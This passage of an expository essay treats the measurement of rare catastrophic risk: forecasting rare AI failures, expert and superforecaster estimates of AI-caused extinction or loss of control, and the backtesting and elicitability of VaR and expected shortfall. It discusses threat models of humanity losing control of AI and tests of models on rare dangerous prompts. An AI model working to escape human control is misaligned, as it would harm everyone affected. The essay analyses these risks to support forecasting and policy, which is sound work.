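*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can be too low even without such learning. If one query in a hundred million is especially dangerous, a test of a million queries will probably include none, but ten billion queries from users will include about a hundred. A line through the test scores then describes only the ordinary queries. In an experiment that used toxic prompts written by real users and measured the chance that an answer would begin with an offensive word, the forecast was too low for all eleven language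 models.

They respond by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During extra training, they repeatedly divide a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They block any adjustment that would reduce the error by making an input riskier. In an experiment where a language model had to keep a password secret, the training cut the average squared error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk. In a simulated grid where an agent had to avoid rare traps, the training cut the error by a factor of 14. The horizon in the grid was the number of tasks, each with a different layout.

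This could make a long-horizon forecast more trustworthy, but only if the large training set contains the rare inputs that the small test misses. A developer who has never seen a kind of attack cannot include it, and has little reason to expect the straight line to hold when that attack occurs.

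## One probability for an all-or-nothing catastrophe

Over a fixed time horizon, the loss distribution for human extinction has only two outcomes: everybody dies with probability p, and nobody dies with probability 1 − p. Once a reader knows p, loss quantiles add nothing. With 8 billion people alive, the 99% VaR is zero if p is at most 1% and 8 billion if p is higher, so it shows only whether p exceeds 1%. If p is below 1%, the 99% ES is 100p times 8 billion, which is just p multiplied by a constant. The choice of risk measure hardly matters either, because of two such hazards, the one with the higher p has the higher exceedance curve, and no sensible measure ranks it as safer.

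A report can still give p for several horizons, add less severe catastrophes, and describe how unsure the analyst is about p.

### Severities and horizons

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts on particular dangers or "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives median forecasts for catastrophe and extinction over three time horizons. A catastrophe means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

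| Median probability that AI causes this | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Each group's column gives two points on an exceedance curve. Superforecasters think a catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times as likely as extinction by then, so they think a catastrophe would probably leave survivors.

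A row shows how the risk is spread over time. The superforecasters' extinction risk rises by about 0.0015 percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, and by 0.007 points a year after that. For the experts, the yearly increase falls from 0.054 points to 0.038. The two groups therefore seem to disagree about when the danger is greatest as well as how great it is, which the 2100 figures alone would not show. (These are differences between medians, so no individual forecaster need hold either view.)

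The probability also depends on how the worst outcome is defined. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about AI tried to find out why. The worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. That meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. When asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the worried group gave 32% and the sceptics 1%. The gap between them shrank from a factor of about 170 to 32, so part of their disagreement was about how completely a disaster would destroy humanity.

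### A family of curves

When an analyst presents an exceedance curve, somebody usually asks how confident the analyst is in it. Kaplan and Garrick thought the question was reasonable but hard to state properly. If a probability already expresses confidence, the person seems to be asking how confident the analyst is in that confidence.

They solve this by separating probability from frequency. A frequency is the result of repeated trials, even imaginary ones, while a probability is a degree of belief. If you are asked about the next toss of a coin, you can answer with one number, but if you are asked what share of 10,000 tosses will be heads, you have to say how likely each possible share is. The first answer can be calculated from the second, because the probability of heads on the next toss is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities.

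If we could run a power plant for millions of years and record how often losses exceeded each size, we would get a single curve. The analyst doesn't know which curve that is, so Kaplan and Garrick assign a probability to each possible curve and draw a family of them, labelled by confidence. For example, the analyst is 90% sure that the true frequency of losses above 1,000 deaths is no higher than the curve labelled 90% shows. The hydrologists' 90% range for the "100-year flood" on the Big Piney River is a slice through a family like this.

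For an all-or-nothing catastrophe, every curve in the family is flat, so the curves differ only in their height f. If the analyst gives probability wᵢ to each possible height fᵢ, the single probability is the average:

p = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

The imaginary trials are harder to describe for extinction than for a power plant, because somebody has to decide what stays the same in each trial. Suppose a researcher gives a 10% probability that AI will wipe out humanity this century, mainly because nobody knows whether current training methods can keep a very capable AI under control. Whether the methods work would be the same in every rerun of the century, so extinction would happen in almost every rerun or almost none, and the 10% would be the researcher's probability for "almost every". Another researcher might think the outcome depends on chance events, such as which company builds a very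 capable AI first, and expect extinction in about 10% of reruns. Both would report the same p, but the first researcher would be much less certain about the share of reruns that end in extinction.

### When the spread matters

The spread makes no difference to a single decision made with no chance to learn more first. If a catastrophe would do harm H, a hazard with a probability of exactly 1% has an expected harm of 0.01H. A hazard whose probability is equally likely to be 0 or 2% has the same expected harm, since ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.02H = 0.01H. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of an AI catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. A planner who had to choose once and for all could compare that limit with the mean probability and ignore the rest of the distribution.

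The mean can be far from the most likely value. A planner who sees a 90% chance that p is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10% has a median of 0.01% and a mean of about 1%. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that "means are misleading" when the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. That is good advice for a report, but a planner who acted on the median would ignore a one-in-ten chance that the danger is a thousand times greater.

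Many people dislike unknown probabilities, even when the mean probability is the same. Daniel Ellsberg pointed out in 1961 that people would rather bet on an urn with a known mix of coloured balls than on one with an unknown mix, whichever colour wins. Someone who endorses this attitude can consistently call a hazard with an unknown probability worse than one with a known probability and the same expected harm, but only if they stop ranking hazards by expected harm.

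With repeated exposure, the spread matters even to a planner who cares only about expected harm. A known 1% risk taken 100 times has a 63% chance of ending in catastrophe, but a risk equally likely to be 0 or 2% has only a 43% chance. For a given mean, a wider spread always lowers this chance, because each further exposure adds less once a catastrophe is already likely. Averaging two models of a yearly hazard before compounding gave too high a figure for the same reason. The spread also affects how much a record without catastrophes should reassure us. After 100 safe exposures, a risk known to be 1% is still 1%, but if it was either 0 or 2%, the probability of the 2% case falls from 50% to 12%, and the risk of the next exposure falls from 1% to about 0.23%.

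The spread also determines whether more evidence is worth gathering. Suppose a new technology would bring a benefit of 1 unit and a catastrophe would do 80 units of harm. With a mean risk of 1%, going ahead has an expected gain of 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. If the risk is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, and a test can show which, the planner can go ahead only in the safe case. This raises the expected gain from 0.2 to 0.5, so the test is worth up to 0.3. If everyone knows that the risk is exactly 1%, the test is worth nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute has used this kind of calculation on questions about AI risk.

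Few decisions about AI are final, since a government can delay a release, set conditions or change its mind. The spread is therefore worth reporting, along with which part of it new evidence could remove in time.

### Asking AI researchers

People who work on AI call their estimate of the probability of disaster their "p(doom)", a half-joking term. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50% for Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the 99% given by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy with the view of another neural network pioneer, Yann LeCun, that the risk is effectively zero. People often quote such figures without a time horizon or a definition of doom, so two people with the same p(doom) may expect different things.

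Surveys at least put the same question to many people. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

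| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Caused by human inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, yet the researchers gave it the highest probability. The difference in means between this version and the first is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding a 100-year limit made little difference. Perhaps the researchers expected nearly all the risk to fall within a century, or paid little attention to the time limit.

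The researchers' answers about timing were also inconsistent. Grace and colleagues asked them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some gave a probability for each of several fixed years, and others gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities. Both formats describe the same kind of curve, but the 50% point was 34 years away in the first group and 17 years away in the second. Quantiles derived from experts' probabilities may therefore differ from the ones those experts would give if asked directly.

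Wording can affect the answers of people without settled views far more than this. In surveys of college graduates that accompanied the 2022 tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the graduates first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Grace and colleagues accept that wording might affect AI researchers similarly, but expect their expertise to reduce the effect.

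Who answers also matters. Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that when organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question, the median answer was around 50%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and the wording, answer format and date also differed.

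In the AI Impacts survey, the median answer is 5% and the mean is 16%, because a minority gave very high answers. Suppose nine forecasters say 0.1% and one says 50%. Their median is 0.1% and their mean is 5.1%. The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer because it works with ratios, is about 0.2%. Commenters in the discussion under *Dissolving AI Risk* argue at length about which average to use. A planner who has to make a single decision and thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right should use 5.1%. A planner who suspects that the tenth misread the question has good reason to use the median. The spread of answers in such a survey measures how much the forecasters disagree, not how unsure any one of them is.

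### The tournament and the expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to get more careful answers by paying for them. Participants in the 2022 tournament spent several months making forecasts, defending them in writing and trying to persuade their teammates. Nobody could be paid after an extinction for having predicted it, so the institute rewarded forecasts for dates after 2030 by "reciprocal scoring", which pays people for predicting the other participants' forecasts.

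The months of argument changed few minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. Those most worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were. The best reciprocal scorers gave lower risk estimates, but Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, because superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

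The experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that gives these risks high priority. About half the experts also dropped out, according to comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys repeatedly. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people in industry and at think tanks, as well as from 58 superforecasters and about a thousand members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. Across all questions, each source accounted for about half of the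 variation. A range of the experts' median forecasts would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty.

The same report misinterpreted a percentage. The panel had read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and predicted what percentage of panelists would later choose each as the best match. The institute first reported these answers as probabilities. A discussion under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that, after readers objected, the institute reworded the result to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". An expert who was certain of that 23% share would assign zero probability to a majority choosing "rapid".

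The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability, in two scenarios, that AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The institute asked the panel about catastrophes in May and June 2026.

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

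A planner who thinks these scenarios are equally likely, and ignores anything in between, gets a probability of 6% by 2100. But by 2030 the planner will know which scenario came true, and the figure will have moved towards 2% or 10%. This spread will shrink with time, so it is worth planning now to review a policy in 2030.

The median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 of a much smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The large difference in severity matters because people call both kinds of disaster "catastrophic". In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026), 272 experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to have catastrophic outcomes. According to MIT FutureTech, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm for 2025 to 2030. The top level included more than a million deaths, but also financial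 losses above $100 billion and a total surveillance state. An expert who used whole points could not express any chance between zero and 1%. The study's 5% and the panel's 1% by 2030 are therefore answers to very different questions.

### Too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They first argue that a legitimate government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, so it must be able to justify the probability it relies on.

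An insurer can justify a probability with records of similar drivers. Astronomers can observe thousands of small asteroid impacts and use physics to extrapolate to the rare large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction from AI has no comparable past cases and no reliable theory, which leaves only personal judgement. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts judged the risk of extinction by 2100 to be 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters judged it to be at least 100 times lower than 12%.

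They argue that a track record can't show whose judgement to trust either. They imagine one forecaster who always reports the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading probabilities. That number assumes the forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 forecasts are enough, or about 1,000 if every event has a true probability below 1%. So it is possible, with effort, to detect that someone exaggerates small risks in general. The more serious difficulty is that someone who forecasts other rare events well may not forecast extinction from AI well.

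The tournament's first results support them on this. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports no significant correlation between accuracy on these and views about long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This counts against the superforecasters' doubts about AI progress, but a forecaster who underestimates how fast AI will improve can still be right that it won't kill everyone.

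Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, for two reasons. The better one is selection bias, since people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it. The other is that the logarithmic score has no upper limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that happens. They conclude that a forecaster with a range of estimates should report the higher end. But as they note themselves, such a forecaster does best by reporting the mean of the range. The mean may be higher than the median, but it is the right figure for a single decision, so the scoring rule does not inflate the estimate.

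Some replies miss their point. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, but they accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that the evidence behind these particular probabilities is too weak. Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using such probabilities in policy in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), presenting them as a complement to scenario planning and a way to track who predicts AI progress well. These are good reasons to collect forecasts, but they don't make a forecast of extinction any more reliable.

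Aryeh Englander made a stronger objection in the comments on the blog then called AI Snake Oil: if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. They put the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which is a defensible political principle but not a finding about the risk. They also recommend policies that would work across a range of possible risks, and a government can't choose those without some idea of the range. If a safeguard is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, a dispute between 0.4% and 3% need not delay it. If it is worthwhile only above 1%, the decision depends on which estimate is right, and the people deciding should be shown the disagreement, not only an average or median.

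Another reader of the essay pointed out that choosing a policy requires an estimate of what it would change, and that it is unclear how a p(doom) deals with cause and effect. An official needs two probabilities, one with the policy and one without it. If a forecaster gives 1% because they expect governments to act, that figure does not show that it would be safe for governments to do nothing. The FutureTech study comes closer than most to providing both probabilities, because it distinguishes between governments and companies carrying on as they are and taking cost-effective precautions.

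## Whether a reported tail can be checked

Nobody can check a probability of extinction against past extinctions. Risk managers can check estimates of smaller, more frequent losses by backtesting, which means comparing past risk figures with the losses that followed. For example, if a bank's daily 99% value at risk (VaR) is correct, losses should exceed it on 1% of days, or about 2.5 times in a year of 250 trading days.

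Counts this small are weak evidence. Suppose a regulator passes any bank with four exceedances or fewer in a year. If exceedances on different days are independent, a bank with correct figures has an 11% chance of failing, and a bank whose losses exceed its figures twice as often as they should has a 44% chance of passing.

Yearly figures are much harder to check. If an insurer correctly estimates its one-in-200-year loss, there is a 78% chance that no loss will exceed the estimate in 50 years (0.995⁵⁰). If losses above the estimate actually occur once every 50 years, that chance is still 36%. An analyst would need 598 years without such a loss to rule out a yearly probability of 0.5% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 15,000 years to rule out Hazard B's 0.02%.

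### Scoring a quantile

Counting exceedances can also fail to detect useless forecasts. A forecaster who reports an impossibly high figure on 99 days out of 100, and an impossibly low one on the hundredth, will have the right number of exceedances. Analysts therefore also use a scoring function, which assigns a penalty to each forecast once the loss is known. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring function gives its true value, and no other, the lowest expected penalty. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, traces the idea to Kent Osband's 1985 work.

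The mean is elicitable, with the squared error as the penalty. So is the α-quantile, with the penalty

S(x, y) = α(y − x) if y > x, and (1 − α)(x − y) if y ≤ x.

At the 99% level, a loss one dollar above the forecast costs 99 times as much as a loss one dollar below it. Raising the forecast by a small amount d saves αd if the loss turns out higher and costs (1 − α)d if it doesn't, so the expected penalty changes by

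d × [(1 − α)P(L ≤ x) − αP(L > x)] = d × [P(L ≤ x) − α].

As the forecast x increases, the expected penalty falls until P(L ≤ x) reaches α and then rises, so it is lowest at the α-quantile. At the 99% level, the expected penalty for Hazard A is 0.98 for a forecast of 100 deaths and 1.98 for a forecast of zero. For Hazard B, it is also 1.98 for a forecast of zero, but almost 100 for a forecast of 10,000.

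The penalty used to score a forecast has to match the quantity being forecast. Gneiting simulated a volatile asset over 100,000 days. A statistician who knew how the asset behaved forecast its mean correctly, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had the lower average absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), because absolute error is the right penalty for a median, not a mean. The statistician had the lower average squared error (5.07 against 7.61).

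Elicitability also ensures only that the correct forecast has the lowest penalty on average. Hazard B's 99.99% quantile is 10,000 deaths. A forecaster who reports it incurs a penalty of 1 in every quiet year, while one who reports zero incurs none until the disaster, when the penalty is 9,999. The correct forecast has half the expected penalty, but there is an 82% chance that the wrong one will still have the lower total after a thousand years.

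### Expected shortfall needs a partner

Expected shortfall (ES), the tail average, is not elicitable. If one forecast has the lowest expected penalty under each of two distributions, it also has the lowest under any mixture of them, because the mixture's expected penalty is a weighted average of the other two. So if two distributions share a value of an elicitable quantity, every mixture of them must have that value too, a condition called convex level sets.

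ES does not meet this condition. In the earlier example of a coin toss that decides which of two risks a region faces, the 99% ES is 2,000 deaths after either result but 2,800 before the toss. Any scoring function that made 2,000 the best forecast after each result would also make it the best forecast before the toss, when the correct figure is 2,800.

The variance fails too, but the mean and variance together are elicitable, because they can be worked out from the averages of L and L², which are both elicitable. Until 2015 it was an open question whether a pair could work without a trick of this kind. Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, proved that VaR and ES at the same level do, under mild conditions. One simple version of their score, for a VaR forecast v and a positive ES forecast e, is

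S(v, e, y) = ln e + (1/e) × [v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − α)].

The expected value of the expression in square brackets is lowest when v is the true VaR, where it equals the ES. If b is that expected value, ln e + b/e is lowest when e equals b, so the expected penalty is lowest when both forecasts are right. In a region facing Hazard B, the correct 99% pair (VaR of zero, ES of 200) has an expected penalty of 6.30, against 7.59 for Hazard A's pair (100 and 100). In a region facing Hazard A, the expected penalty is 5.61 for Hazard A's pair and 6.30 for Hazard B's.

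A report that gives both VaR and ES therefore allows a comparison that ES alone does not. But *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) points out that the joint score compares only the pair, so if one forecaster has the better VaR and another the better ES, it cannot show whose ES is better. Emmer and colleagues suggest scoring the VaR first, then treating it as fixed and scoring the ES by its squared error on the losses beyond the VaR. At the 99% level, a year of daily data provides only two or three such losses, and Emmer and colleagues concede that ES needs a much longer record than VaR for the same certainty.

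Kou and Peng (2014), in *On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk*, would rather replace ES with the median loss in the tail, which they call median shortfall. The 99% median shortfall is simply the 99.5% VaR, so it is elicitable. They argue, correctly, that ES can also fail to reveal a huge, rare loss. But median shortfall ignores how bad the worst half of the tail is, and for Hazard B it is zero at the 99% level. (Expectiles, which minimise a lopsided squared error, can be both coherent and elicitable, but Emmer and colleagues find them less intuitive.)

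### Testing one forecaster or comparing two

Analysts can backtest ES, although Gneiting's result led some people to doubt it. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) explains that testing one forecaster requires only a statistic whose distribution is known if the forecasts are correct, and such statistics exist for ES. Elicitability matters for comparing forecasters, because the analyst then needs a penalty that is lower on average for the better forecast.

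They illustrate the difference with 10,000 simulations of 250 days of investment returns, whose average changes every day. A careful method uses the current day's average, while a crude one uses only the long-run distribution of returns. When the bank used the careful method and the regulator's standard method was the crude one, two traditional tests and two comparisons each gave the bank a clear pass in 87% to 94% of the simulations.

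When the methods were swapped, the traditional tests tended to accept the bank's crude figures, even though better ones were available. Losses exceed the crude VaR at the right rate over the long run, so a traditional test has little to detect. Comparing the two methods can reveal the difference because the careful method has a lower average penalty.

Comparing a bank's forecasts with those of a standard method also lets a regulator decide who bears the burden of proof. The regulator can pass the bank unless its forecasts are demonstrably worse, or only if they are demonstrably better. Under the stricter rule, which Fissler and colleagues liken to trials of new medicines, a short record counts against the bank, whereas in a traditional backtest it makes a bad model harder to reject.

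### One level or several

ES is an average of quantiles, so testing several quantiles is an indirect way to test it. Emmer and colleagues proposed the approximation

ES(α) ≈ ¼ [VaR(α) + VaR(0.75α + 0.25) + VaR(0.5α + 0.5) + VaR(0.25α + 0.75)].

For the 97.5% ES, the four levels are 97.5%, 98.125%, 98.75% and 99.375%. The approximation uses the smallest loss in each quarter of the tail, so it tends to be too low, by about 6% for a normal distribution centred on zero and 30% for a Pareto tail with index 2. For Hazard B, it gives zero, but the true figure is 80. Emmer and colleagues accept that somebody must still inspect the most extreme losses by hand.

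*Multinomial VaR Backtests* (Kratz, Lok and McNeil, 2016) turned the idea into a test. Four levels divide the possible losses into five bins. Over 1,000 days, a correct model should put about 975 days in the lowest bin and 6.25 in each of the others. The Pearson test adds up (O − E)²/E over the bins, where O is the observed count and E is the expected count. The Nass test adjusts this for bins with small expected counts. The likelihood-ratio test checks whether a shifted and stretched normal curve would explain the counts much better than the reported levels do.

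They then simulated a bank that assumes normally distributed losses when the true distribution has a heavier tail. The true distributions were Student t distributions with 5 and 3 degrees of freedom (fewer means a heavier tail), and a skewed version with more weight on large losses. All had the same mean and standard deviation as the bank's model, but their 97.5% ES was higher by 17%, 24% and 43%. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 simulated backtests that rejected the bank's model. In the rows marked "normal", the model is correct, so every rejection is a false alarm, which should happen about 5% of the time.

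| True losses | Days | One level (99%) | Pearson, 4 levels | Nass, 4 levels | Likelihood ratio, 4 levels | Likelihood ratio, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 250 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Normal | 1,000 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Student t, 5 | 250 | 17.7 | 14.1 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 21.6 |
| Student t, 5 | 1,000 | 33.0 | 40.2 | 39.5 | 46.4 | 61.8 |
| Student t, 3 | 250 | 13.5 | 13.7 | 12.1 | 24.4 | 35.4 |
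| Student t, 3 | 1,000 | 22.3 | 55.6 | 54.1 | 75.4 | 87.7 |
| Skewed t, 3 | 250 | 31.2 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 33.5 | 46.5 |
| Skewed t, 3 | 1,000 | 66.2 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 88.1 | 95.3 |

With 1,000 days, testing several levels is clearly better than testing one. With 250 days, the Pearson and Nass tests do no better than a simple count at the 99% level, and even with eight levels they miss the bad model more than half the time. For the Student distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, the eight-level test needs 2,000 days to reach a detection rate of 89.5%, against 59.9% for one level. Adding levels therefore doesn't make up for a short record. Kratz and colleagues recommend four or eight levels and a record longer than 250 days.

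They also tested several models on daily losses from the S&P 500 share index from 1976 to 2015, in four-year periods. One model allowed for changing volatility and heavy tails. From 2008 to 2011, which includes the financial crisis, losses exceeded this model's 99% VaR on 15 days when about 10 were expected. That excess was too small for the one-level test to reject the model. The eight-level test rejected it. Losses had exceeded the 97.5% level on 48 days instead of 25, and on 14 of those days they fell in a narrow band where about three were expected.

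A count at the 97.5% level alone would have caught this failure. In the simulations, though, that level was nearly useless, because the normal and heavy-tailed distributions have similar 97.5% quantiles. It makes sense to test several levels, because nobody knows in advance where a model will go wrong.

### Tails that scores cannot separate

Reporting the whole distribution does not solve the problem. A scoring rule for whole distributions is called proper if no forecast has a lower expected penalty than the true distribution. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that, under any proper rule with finite expected penalties, a forecast with a very different extreme tail can have an expected penalty almost as low as the true distribution's. Because the result concerns expected penalties, a longer record does not remove the problem.

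Let G be the true distribution and F one with a heavier tail. A forecaster reports a mixture M, with weight λ on F and 1 − λ on G. Write S(P, Q) for the expected penalty of forecasting P when Q is true. Because the rule is proper, M is at least as good a forecast as G when M is true, and F is at least as good as M when F is true. Combining these two facts gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, F) − S(F, F)].

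The right-hand side shrinks to zero as λ does. But the far tail of M is as heavy as that of F, up to a constant factor, however small λ is.

Suppose a region faces only Hazard A, and a forecaster adds a one-in-a-million yearly chance of 8 billion deaths. The forecast maximum loss rises from 100 deaths to 8 billion, and the forecast expected loss from 2 to about 8,002, but the expected penalty under the logarithmic score rises by only about a millionth a year. The penalty for the opposite mistake is also small. If the true chance is one in a million and the forecaster says one in a billion, the expected penalty rises by about six millionths a year.

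The maximum loss and the tail index of a mixture depend only on its heaviest component. Brehmer and Strokorb show that such quantities are not elicitable, and that in most realistic settings adding any finite list of well-behaved elicitable figures does not help. Of the five measures that Guégan and Tarrant want banks to report, the VaR and ES figures can be scored in pairs, but the maximum loss cannot be scored at all. Analysts who extrapolate with a tail index have the same problem, since no score can confirm that the index is right.

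The theorem covers every proper rule, so giving extreme losses more weight in the score does not avoid it. The choice of rule still matters because different proper rules can rank the same models differently when data are limited, as Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) point out in *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*. But Brehmer and Strokorb note that people usually want a tail index only as a step towards a high quantile or an ES, and scores can assess those, given enough data.

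### Forecasting COVID-19 deaths

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub tested quantile reporting on a large scale by collecting weekly forecasts from many research groups during the pandemic. A forecast of deaths in a state gave 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for each of the next four weeks, and the groups soon saw the outcomes.

*Constructing elicitable risk measures* (2025) notes that an analyst can score several elicitable quantities, such as quantiles, together by adding up their separate penalties. Fissler and Ziegel proved that, under some technical conditions, every valid score for a set of quantiles is a sum of this kind.

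The sum can hide a failure at one level or horizon, so analysts also check coverage, the share of outcomes that fall within a forecast range. A 95% range should contain 95% of outcomes at every horizon. Larger errors at longer horizons are acceptable if the ranges widen to match. In the organisers' 2022 evaluation of death forecasts, the average penalty 20 weeks ahead was three to five times as large as one week ahead. This ratio measures how much harder the longer forecasts were, not whether their ranges were wide enough.

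Fifty states provide 2,600 outcomes a year for each horizon, and about 26 of them should exceed the 99% quantile. This is ten times as many as a bank gets from a year of daily losses, but the outcomes are far from independent, because a new variant can raise deaths in many states at once. The problem is worse at longer horizons, because by the time a surprise becomes visible, forecasters have already issued several weeks of four-week-ahead forecasts that didn't allow for it. The highest quantile was 99% for a single week, which deaths in a given state should exceed about once in two years, so even this unusually rich record can't be used to check forecasts of anything close to a once-in-a-century loss.

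### Which cells evidence can reach

For any quantile level α and time horizon, the expected number of exceedances is the number of separate periods of that length in the record times 1 − α. The table shows this number for 50 years of data, with 250 trading days a year.

| Confidence level | 1 day | 10 days | 1 year | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 625 | 62.5 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 99% | 125 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
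| 99.9% | 12.5 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 99.99% | 1.25 | 0.125 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

Ten expected exceedances is a reasonable minimum for checking a quantile. With that many, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate has about an 84% chance of detecting a true rate twice the reported one. By this standard, 50 years of data are enough to check daily quantiles up to 99.9% and ten-day quantiles up to 99%, but not any quantile in the table for a year or longer. Even the daily figures assume that exceedances are independent and that the same forecasting method was used for all 50 years.

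Pooling data from similar cases makes it possible to check more extreme quantiles. A thousand similar dams observed for 50 years provide 50,000 dam-years, enough for about 50 exceedances of a correct 99.9% yearly quantile, if the dams fail independently. No such pool exists for a pandemic or any other disaster that strikes everywhere at once.

Evidence can count against a reported tail figure even when it cannot confirm it. If a yearly 99.9% quantile is correct, the chance of one or more exceedances in 50 years is just under 5%, so a single exceedance would be good reason to doubt the figure. Fifty years without one would be only weak evidence for it.

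## Which tail figures regulators require

Regulators require tail figures even where no record is long enough to check them. European insurers must hold capital against a one-in-200-year loss, and the operator of an American nuclear waste repository must estimate how much radioactive material could escape over 10,000 years.

| Rule | Tail figure | Horizon | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, capital | 97.5% ES under stress | 10 to 120 days | Capital for trading losses |
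| Basel, backtest | 99% VaR | 1 day | Size of that capital, permission to use a model |
| Solvency II (EU insurers) | 99.5% VaR | 1 year | Required capital |
| Swiss Solvency Test | 99% ES | 1 year | Required capital |
| 40 CFR 191 (US nuclear waste) | 90% and 99.9% quantiles of releases | 10,000 years | Approval of the repository |

### Banks

The Basel Committee is a group of central banks and regulators that agrees minimum standards for banks. It cannot pass laws, as Guégan and Tarrant point out, so its members have to write the standards into their own laws. In the late 1990s, the Committee began letting banks use their own models to calculate the capital they need for trading losses, based on a ten-day 99% VaR. After the 2008 financial crisis, it switched to a 97.5% ES because VaR does not measure the size of the losses beyond it.

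The lower confidence level roughly offsets the change of measure if losses are normally distributed, but not if the tail is heavier.

| Losses | 99% VaR | 97.5% ES | 99.5% VaR | 99% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 2.33 | 2.34 | 2.58 | 2.67 |
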